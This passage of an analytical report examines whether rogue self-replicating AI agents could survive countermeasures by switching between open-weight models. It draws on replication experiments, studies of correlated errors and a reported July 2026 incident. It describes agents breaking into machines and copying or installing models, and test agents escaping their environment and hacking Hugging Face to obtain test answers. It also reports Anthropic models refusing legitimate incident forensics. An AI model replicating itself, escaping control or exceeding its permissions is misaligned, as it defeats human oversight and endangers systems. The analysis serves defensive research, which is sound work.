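| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

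The published rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That makes sense for measuring ability, but a refusal also leaves a rogue lineage without a new copy, so the last column is more relevant to a lineage using these models unmodified. A derivative that refused less often could do better than its parent, which is one way fine-tuned versions might add useful variety.

The three smaller Qwen models are the easiest to compare because they ran on the same type of processor and in the same scaffold. Qwen3.6-27B did best, although with only 48 runs its true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%. The difference between the two 35-billion-parameter models is less certain. The newer one had all four of their successes, but that would happen about 9% of the time even if the two were equally good. The newer model also gained full control of the target in 81% of runs, compared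 with 36% for the older one, so it is probably more capable.

Copies could make further copies, but not often. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs when attacking a second target and in 6% at the third stage, again leaving out refusals. At a 6% success rate, an agent would need about 17 attempts on average to leave one successor, and a population needs more than one successor per agent to recover. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That was a single chain, so it doesn't give a success rate.

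Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) covered many more developers in an older study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 models from nine families at Fudan University in Shanghai. They put every model in the same scaffold and gave it ten attempts to create a separate, running copy of itself on a device it could already access. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters and succeeded once, and one with 123 billion succeeded seven times.

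Ten trials are too few to rule a model out. A model that succeeds in 10% of trials would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 models may also have been able to copy themselves. But the models were less independent than the number of families suggests, because the two listed under DeepSeek were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further.

The successes came from more than one developer's models. The only 123-billion-parameter models in the test were two versions of Mistral Large, and Air and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also reached 70%. The Fudan group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported success with a Llama model.

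Pan and colleagues saw copying only in models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so many more would probably pass the Fudan task today. The task was easier than Palisade's, however, because the agents didn't have to break into anything.

A model's inclination to copy itself is also different from its ability to do so. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which found that more than half of the models it tested attempted to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and controlled a group of machines. That result helps predict which models might start copying themselves without being told to. It doesn't show that more models could keep a lineage going after an attack, because a model that tries to copy itself can still fail.

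Testing skills separately can also overstate how many models are usable. When Black and colleagues split replication into component tasks, the models often did well at obtaining computing resources but struggled to install copies and keep them running. They caution that a model could pass every component task and still fail at the whole process. A model that completes each of five steps 80% of the time, for example, will finish all five only 33% of the time.

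### When one model installs another

The Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy their own weights, so Air and colleagues put the files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the starting machine for the agents to install.

This directly tested model substitution, because a rogue agent that rented a closed model and expected to lose its account would need to do much the same thing first.

Claude Opus 4.6 installed the Qwen model in 81% of runs, while the Qwen model installed itself in only 19%. Both were installing the same files, so the difference must come from the agent doing the work. The scaffold may explain part of it. The Claude agent did the whole job in one session, whereas the Qwen agent had to start a second agent to handle the copying, and half of the Qwen runs that had gained full control of the target failed at that handover. But earlier versions of Claude, which worked in the same way as Opus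 4.6, did far worse. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 16%, so agents have only recently become able to install another model reliably.

A strong agent can evidently set up a model that is much worse at copying, and the lineage then has to continue with that weaker model. If Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and that copy made one attempt of its own, both steps would succeed roughly 7 to 15% of the time, based on Qwen's success rates against the first two targets. Nobody has tested the two steps together, since the reported chains all began with a Qwen model.

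The agents also didn't have to find a substitute, because the researchers had chosen one and supplied its files. In some runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the starting machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The agents were still installing the model they had been told to install, but these runs show that an agent can use the public pool of models without anyone suggesting it.

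Small models can set up other models as well. Zhou and Freeman report that a Qwen model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small Nvidia board to Apple computers and data-centre processors. The installed model was Llama 3.1 8B, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. An agent that can do this isn't restricted to machines its makers planned for, which would help it if a countermeasure made one type of hardware unavailable.

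Zhou and Freeman also tested the full replication sequence on eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of its five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, rather than itself, on each device. The Llama copies could answer requests, but GLM-5.2 did the reasoning, so shutting down its server would have stopped the spread. To replace the original model successfully, the installed model must also be able to take over its work.

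Smaller models had trouble even when help was available. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen model could ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but 华尔街见闻 reports that this made no difference because the small model didn't know what to ask. Notes from earlier attempts helped it much more. A weak model in a rogue population might therefore benefit less from access to a stronger agent than from a written record of what had worked before.

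### What the hardware allows

The most capable open-weight models need hardware that is hard to obtain. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Even at four bits each, its weights would take up about 372 gigabytes and need five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or sixteen consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Zhou and Freeman had much smaller devices in mind, and ran their tests on Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each and had at most four gigabytes of memory.

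A larger model, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, did run when it was split across fifteen of these boxes, with two layers on each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or around a thousand words an hour. In this arrangement, a lineage would need fifteen more boxes for every new copy of the model.

At such speeds, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and the Gemma model would need 71 to 150 hours, according to the study's estimates as reported by Tom's Hardware. If an agent needs several days to make one copy, defenders have more time to find it before it finishes.

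Mirai was a network of infected household devices that appeared in 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) cites a comparison of responses to Mirai in which 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, and 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, a population would have to double about every 3.8 days to stay the same size under quarantine, or every 7.2 days without notification. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to double within days, so an ordinary quarantine might decide whether it grew or shrank. The calculation ignores reinfection, and AI agents might be harder to remove than Mirai was.

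Models that fit on one cheap device can struggle with even simple tasks. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory. The model had three rules and a list of three devices it could control, but it reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal test of an older model, but it illustrates why a model that runs on a device may still be useless for operating an agent there.

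An agent on a machine too weak to run a capable model can use one running on another machine. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto's CleverHans Lab described a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Infected machines with a suitable processor ran the model, which did the reasoning for lighter agents on other machines.

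The Toronto researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines. Only five of the machines had graphics processors, according to Black & White Path's *Self‑Replicating AI Worm Uses Local Open‑Weight Models to Scan CVEs and Propagate*. The worm spread to about 62% of the network on average, or roughly 20 machines, of which at most five could have been running the model. Defenders could have stopped the reasoning for all the other infected machines by disabling those five.

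A small model was enough in the Toronto experiment, but Zhou and Freeman found that small models couldn't complete their sequence. The scaffold may explain some of the difference. The newsletter Import AI (2026) notes that the Toronto agent had ready-made tools for the copying stage, where it succeeded 88% of the time. The hardware and targets also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a scaffold effect would fit the failures in the Palisade experiment, many of which happened because an agent ran out of space for text or a file transfer took too long. With a better scaffold, some models that now fail might succeed.

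The Toronto experiment tested one model, so it says nothing about whether different models would have survived a countermeasure.

### Weak targets and explicit instructions

Several experts have objected that these experiments were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described the Palisade system as "more a worm with a planner attached".

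The researchers concede much of this. Air and colleagues built each target with a single, fairly simple weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection. They told the agents what to do and which machine to attack. They think the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding a vulnerable machine with a suitable processor. Zhou and Freeman left the emulated devices without any authentication, and La Nouvelle Tribune quotes them describing the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton quotes them as concluding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

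So the success rates poorly predict how often agents would succeed against real systems. They are more useful for comparing models, because the models in the main Palisade comparison faced the same target.

The objection also matters less for the part of the task most relevant to substitution, which begins once the agent controls a machine. Among runs that reached that point, Claude Opus 4.6 got a model working 83% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 57%, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 30%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 16%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all nine such runs. Models therefore differ greatly even after breaking in. Monitoring could still interrupt this stage, since moving tens of gigabytes to a new machine is easy to notice.

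Failures in an easy test are more informative than successes. A model that couldn't copy itself to a poorly defended machine using the researchers' scaffold would be very unlikely to copy itself to a well-defended one with the same scaffold. A model that succeeded in the easy test might or might not succeed against a well-defended machine.

Because the models were explicitly instructed to copy themselves, the experiments are poor evidence about whether a model would begin doing so unprompted. But testing what models can do when instructed is reasonable for the scenario here, which starts with an existing rogue population whose agents might have inherited an instruction to copy themselves from a person who released them.

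### How many variants are usable

The following table brings together the results that bear on variety.

| Experiment | Open-weight models that succeeded | Hardware | Did one model set up another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 11 of 32, given access to the target | A laboratory server | No, each copied itself |
| Air and colleagues | 3 of 4, all Qwen | One or two data-centre processors | Yes, Claude and GPT installed Qwen |
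| CleverHans Lab | The only one tested | 33 machines, five with graphics processors | No |
| Zhou and Freeman | Only GLM-5.2 | Eight emulated devices, with GLM-5.2 on a separate server | Yes, GLM-5.2 installed Llama |

None of the experiments showed agents surviving for long against people trying to remove them, so they have not established that even one variant is usable. They can provide a rough count of candidate variants.

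Among models that run on one or two data-centre processors, the evidence for self-copying is strongest for the three Qwen models from the Palisade experiment and the model in the Toronto worm. The three Qwen models come from one developer and two successive generations, so they may share many weaknesses. They might count as a single variant against a countermeasure that exploits something in Qwen's training.

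More models can probably copy themselves on a large server. GLM-5.2 can direct the whole sequence in a simplified setting, and some of the other leading open-weight models are probably about as capable. If each of the seven to ten leading developers had at least one suitable model, there would be up to ten separately developed candidates. This is a guess based on the models' general ability, since nobody has tested most of them on replication.

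Even fewer models fit on a good consumer graphics card. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could fit on one if quantized to four bits, but Air and colleagues ran them on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. Quantization might make the models less reliable at long tasks, so an experiment would have to test the quantized versions before they could count as able to copy themselves.

No model has been shown to complete the sequence on cheap household devices. According to Zhou and Freeman, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, even the smallest model that can complete it is, for now, too large for these devices to run.

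Because of this gap, the variety of models a rogue population can use depends on its hardware. A population with access to large servers might be able to choose among models from several developers. If defenders cut off those servers, the population would also lose access to most of the models it could switch to.

Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Several developers release models of that size, so if the projection is right, the number of models that can copy themselves and run on modest hardware could rise from almost none to several within months.

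The projection assumes that copying ability follows general ability, which the Fudan results support only loosely. Claude's success rate in the Palisade test rose from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart, so general progress may not predict when a particular model will succeed. Tom's Hardware adds that a more capable small model would still run very slowly on cheap devices. Such devices could therefore be able to run a model that can copy itself well before a population could grow on them.

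### What an experiment on variety would need

None of these experiments can show whether variety saves a population, because each tested its models separately and none introduced a countermeasure partway through. Pan and colleagues at Fudan came closest. They reported some successful copies onto devices with missing software, restricted network access or too little storage, but they didn't test a mixed population in which only some models could survive.

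A suitable experiment would start with a closed network of agents running several unrelated models, with known numbers of each. Researchers would pair each model with more than one scaffold so that they could tell whether the model or the scaffold had helped agents survive. After letting the population grow, they would apply a countermeasure and count the survivors of each type. They would then have to check whether the survivors made further copies.

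The results would mean little without comparison populations of the same size that each ran a single model. The researchers would also need to choose the countermeasures before they knew which models would resist them. Otherwise they could produce almost any result by picking a countermeasure that happened to spare one model. Ideally, they would try several countermeasures aimed at different parts of the agent.

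Only some of the populations should have access to public models. If just those populations recovered, the agents must have fetched a new model after the countermeasure arrived. If both groups recovered equally often, the variants already present were probably enough to recover.

The experiment would need many repetitions because survival depends partly on chance. Suppose two agents in a population of 40 run a resistant model, and each has an 18% chance of founding a lasting line, as in the earlier example. At least one line would survive in about 33% of trials, so a single trial would most likely end in extinction even though the variety was useful. In 30 trials, about ten populations should recover.

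Researchers could give the agents access to the other machines, as in the Fudan experiment, so the agents wouldn't need to break into anything. The countermeasure could be a change to the network's rules that stops some types of agent from running. This would leave out the hardest part of real replication, but it would measure whether a mixed population recovers more often than a uniform one, which the existing experiments do not.

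## Whether different models fail together

Up to ten developers might have a model that can copy itself, but that wouldn't necessarily give a rogue population ten separate chances of surviving a countermeasure.

### Variants and independent chances

Suppose a population has 20 variants, each with a 5% chance of surviving a particular countermeasure. If they survive or fail independently, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But if the 20 variants belong to three families whose members always survive or fail together, there are only three independent outcomes, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

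Effective diversity expresses the difference as a number of independent variants. If each variant survives with probability p, and at least one of them survives with probability P, then

effective diversity = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

This gives 3 for the three families, regardless of how many members each has. Adding a hundred more variants from the same families would leave the chance of survival at 14%, while adding one variant from a fourth, unrelated family would raise it to 19%.

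Variants can also share a fate without being related. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a simple case in which a fraction π of test questions defeats every model, and on the remaining questions each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail on a question is then

π + (1 − π)α^m.

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't change. Likewise, if half of the countermeasures defenders might try would stop every variant, no number of variants could raise the chance of survival above 50%.

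The table compares these cases for 20 variants. In every row, any one variant has a 5% chance of surviving.

| How the fates of the 20 variants are linked | Chance that at least one survives | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64% | 20 |
| Half of countermeasures stop all of them | 44% | About 11 |
| Three families, each with a single fate | 14% | 3 |
| Nine in ten countermeasures stop all of them | 10% | About 2 |
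| All 20 survive or fail together | 5% | 1 |

Researchers usually measure how often two models fail together, but these pairwise rates don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose defenders pick at random from four countermeasures, and a population has three variants that each survive two of the four. In one case, one countermeasure stops all three variants, and each of the others stops a different one. In another case, one countermeasure stops none of them, and each of the others stops a different pair. In both cases, any two variants survive together under exactly one countermeasure, so the correlation between them is zero. But the whole population dies out a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second. Chen proves that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models.

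### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

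(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On a multiple-choice test, it is the chance that both pick the right answer plus the chance that both pick the same wrong one, assuming wrong picks are spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options per question, it is about 81.3%. If the models actually agreed on 91% of the questions, their CAPA score would be about 0.52. A score of zero means that two models agree only as often as independent ones would.

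An older measure, error consistency, makes a similar correction but counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers. CAPA counts that as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigned to every option, so two models that were nearly undecided between A and B count as similar even if one chose A and the other chose B.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to the results of 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that models from the same developer wouldn't inflate the similarity scores. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. This is unfavourable for a rogue population because only fairly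 capable models can run a self-copying agent, and those are the models whose mistakes overlap most.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm the figures were 60% and 33%. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and they tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction. In all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors.

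Closed models seem to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if researchers calculated the human correlations the same way. The three models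 are also several generations old.

### Developer and family names

It would be convenient if one could estimate effective diversity by counting developers. The evidence suggests that this would give too high a number.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much a shared origin adds to agreement between models. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same basic architecture. But models of average accuracy with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, some 27 points above chance, so a shared company or architecture does not explain most of the agreement. On Helm, a shared company added only about two points.

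Chen found the same pattern in 15 models from nine developers. On a mixture of easier tests, the correlation between errors was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Small models, which matter most for a population on home computers, may also fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities and reports an average error correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme errors. Errors weren't distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were one of Google's Gemma models and one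 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

Most of these tests used questions, but agents carry out tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and a program checked whether each agent had followed its rules. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. Giving one agent a different model reduced their tendency to fail together. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, using a model from another company did not reduce it significantly further. Some of the joint failures may have been errors passed along, because the second agent started from the first one's work.

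Some similarities between models' errors have no known explanation. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Counting variants by developer would treat them as two separate variants despite this overlap.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, conclude from the work of Goel, Kim and their colleagues that provider and family labels are weak evidence of whether models are independent. They tested file compression as a possible alternative. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so if one model's responses help it compress another's, the two models probably write in similar patterns. Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses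 to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They repeated the measurement on scrambled responses to remove similarities due only to how often each character appeared.

Pairs of models that shared fewer patterns were less likely to make the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The correlation between dissimilarity and shared mistakes was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. A score for shared mistakes, where zero is chance, fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Compression therefore gives some information that model names don't, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

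### Why unrelated models share blind spots

One likely cause of shared failures is that developers train their models on overlapping data, much of it from the public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when several models learn from the same dataset. Some mistakes come from randomness in training, so another model trained on the same data may avoid them. Others come from a gap in the data, and every model trained on that data may share them.

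Suppose one example in a million shows a particular kind of situation. A dataset of a million random examples has a 37% chance of containing none. If three developers train on that one dataset, there is a 37% chance that all three models are trained without an example of the situation. If each developer independently collects a million examples, that chance falls to 5%.

The proofs by Cohen and colleagues concern much simpler learning systems than language models, but their logic suggests a problem for rogue agents. A new kind of countermeasure would be missing from every developer's training data, so all the models would have to work out a response from general knowledge, much of it learned from the same sources.

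Shared data may be only part of the explanation. Spiro suggests that similar human feedback and similar architectures also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with later training contributing to the similarity.

### How often every model fails

A population survives if even one of its variants does, so the most relevant statistic is how often all the models in a group fail at once. Chen measured this for 67 models from 21 developers, including recent ones such as GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

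The best single model failed on 16.4% of the problems. Two independent models of that quality would both fail on about 2.7%, but the 67 real models together left a larger share unsolved. Part of the excess could be due to errors in the answer key, which make every model appear to fail.

Correlations between pairs of models understated how often all of them failed together. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed rate. Its predictions were accurate for pairs but became less accurate as the group grew. Eighteen models all failed on five of 63 difficult programming problems.

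Joint failure was much rarer on multiple-choice tests. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, and for every question, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free responses, all the models failed on ten of them. A list of options lets some model succeed by luck or by recognizing the answer. Rogue agents facing a countermeasure wouldn't have such a list, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

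Hiring is another example, since an applicant needs an interview with only one employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. By the formula for effective diversity, the 20 firms gave applicants the equivalent of between five and six independent chances. However, some firms used the same model, and some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models' low rankings were correct.

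Some members of a population can survive even when their failures are highly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A rogue population can recover without its agents agreeing on the right response, as long as enough of them have it.

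*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models with an average correlation of about 0.52 gave as much information as 1.6 independent ones. That figure describes the precision of their combined judgement, not the chance that at least one of them is right. That chance depends on how often all five fail together, so it could be higher or lower than for 1.6 independent models.

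### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Most of the entries in the public pool are derivatives, so it matters how much they differ from their parents. Even exact copies of a model don't always fail together, because language models usually generate text partly at random. When Chen sampled repeatedly from one model, the correlation between its errors was 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. A derivative's errors should correlate with its parent's less than an exact copy's would, but more than an unrelated model's would.

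The clearest example is Meta's vision-language model Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which Kim and colleagues believe is based on the text-only Llama 3.1 70B. When both models got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Adding image processing apparently left mistakes about text almost unchanged. This is only one pair, and fine-tuning aimed at a particular behaviour, such as refusing requests, could change that behaviour much more.

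Quantization can change individual answers even when average accuracy stays the same. Goel and colleagues describe a measure that counts *flips*, questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a model and its quantized copy are both right on 70% of questions. If only the original is right on 3% of all questions, and only the copy is right on another 3%, the flip rate is 6%. The copy then succeeds on only a tenth of the questions the original fails, while an unrelated model with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would succeed on 70% of them.

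These numbers are invented, and the correlation studies mostly compare separately released models rather than a model with its quantized copies. But they illustrate why a copy that behaves only slightly differently would add little effective diversity. Heavier compression changes more answers, mostly for the worse. *Saying, Not Knowing* found that some heavily compressed builds were useless, so a copy different enough to survive a countermeasure might also be too damaged to run an agent.

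### Inherited traces and inherited weaknesses

Derivatives can also keep recognizable signs of their origin. Researchers have developed *lineage attestation*, which tests whether one model was derived from another, mainly to help developers prove that someone has taken their work. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this to tracing ancestry through genes.

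Shang and colleagues first subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. They add this difference to the weights the parent had before its training, which gives a third model that represents only the change. They give all three models the same test inputs and convert the responses into lists of numbers. If the child came from the parent, the numbers for the child and the third model should add up to those for the parent. They report that the test works reliably on language models, image generators and image classifiers, including some altered to disguise their origin.

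To use this method, defenders would first have to capture a copy of a rogue agent's weights. Other methods need only a model's responses. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify a model from sequences of whole numbers it produces on request. With one response from each of 51 models, the method named the right family out of 17 in 97.6% of cases. With four or five responses, it always named the right family, but it still confused some models within the same family. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares 94 models by their one-word answers to requests such as naming a colour. Both studies used models that answer anyone's questions, and these are easier to identify than an unknown agent on someone else's computer.

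Defenders who recognize a model might then know which weakness to look for, though they would still have to stop it. This would work on a whole family only if derivatives inherited the weakness as well as the trace that identifies them.

Some evidence suggests that models from the same developer share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, used grammar questions that had tricked a panel of models from five developers. To check whether this put other models from those developers at a disadvantage, the paper rescored each developer's models on questions chosen without regard to that developer's panel member. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for those of DeepSeek and xAI, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the questions that tricked one model had also been harder for its relatives. Defenders would be relying on a similar effect if they found a weakness in one model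 and used it against the whole family, although the relatives in this test did only somewhat worse.

### From wrong answers to survival

None of these studies tested whether agents survive a countermeasure. How far their results apply depends on why the countermeasure stops an agent.

The results should carry over best when survival requires solving a problem. Suppose defenders change a network so that the agents' usual way of installing copies no longer works, and only agents that find another way can still multiply. This resembles an open-ended test, so models that fail the same difficult test tasks would probably fail together here too. Agents could try again, which a test usually doesn't allow, but retrying helps only with mistakes that vary between attempts. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, a model's repeated estimates varied independently around an error that other models tended to share,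 so more attempts would not have removed that error.

A countermeasure could also depend on agents making a particular mistake, such as taking a decoy computer for a real one. In that case, how often models agree on wrong answers is the more relevant measure. If models from different developers make the same mistakes, a decoy that fools one has a good chance of fooling others.

Other countermeasures might exploit a peculiarity of a single model. Models from different developers share many mistakes, but the success of *One Sequence Is Enough* shows that they also have distinctive habits. A weakness tied to such a habit might affect only one model and its derivatives. The correlation studies would then overstate how vulnerable a mixed population is, and model family would be a good guide to which agents survive.

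Benchmark results are of very little use for predicting the effects of countermeasures that act on something other than the model's decisions. Two models that make completely different mistakes would both stop working if they relied on the same faulty inference engine, much as maize hybrids with different nuclear genes succumbed to the same blight in 1970. If only one of two models fits on a home computer, they could fare differently even if they make identical mistakes. Tieman and Markou also left scaffolds out of their experiment, and they note that memory, tools and communication between agents could increase or reduce the differences between models.

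Finally, defenders could test countermeasures on all the leading open-weight models in advance and keep those that stop the most models. Failures would then be more strongly correlated than on an ordinary test. In Chen's formula, this would raise π, the share of cases in which everything fails.

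## What happened when models were withdrawn or refused

Nobody has seen a rogue AI population respond to a countermeasure. The closest evidence comes from people and ordinary software that lost the use of a model and needed another. These cases can show whether a capable replacement existed and how soon someone was using it.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and the agents escaped from the test environment to look for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

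Hugging Face's staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agents had done. They first gave the work to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

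The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours and estimate that it would usually have taken days. The company published its account on 16 July, in the same week that it detected the break-in, so the switch took a few days at most.

GLM-5.2 was about a month old, and Z.ai had not made it for this emergency. The investigators turned to this publicly available model after their first choice failed, so it resembles the resistant fly that arrives from the next farm. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. A defender who did this would have the equivalent of standing variation.

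It is less clear which difference between the models mattered. GLM-5.2 had a different developer and different training, but it also ran on Hugging Face's own hardware, where no provider could block a request. If the obstacle was a filter Anthropic had placed around its models, a privately run copy of Fable might have done the job just as well. Opus and Fable are also both Anthropic models, so their refusals don't show that every American model would have refused.

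Few organizations have as much computing hardware as Hugging Face. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a smaller company could manage with the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines. That is plausible, since together they have about 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model's weights at four bits per parameter. But it doesn't settle whether Qwen3.6-27B would have been good enough.

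Defenders evidently use the same public models that rogue agents might use. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praises open models for letting his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument. Even so, a rule that kept GLM-5.2 off public websites to deny it to rogue agents could also have denied it to the people investigating those agents. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, went further and argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

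The attacking agents also adapted, but the published accounts describe them changing their methods, not their models. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Forlini reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, and they kept trying other approaches until some worked. This is closer to new mutation than to standing variation, because the agents worked out their responses as they went.

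Hugging Face's response would have worked against agents running any model. The company closed the flaw the attacking agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It couldn't have aimed a countermeasure at one model, because on 16 July it still didn't know which models were used in the attack.

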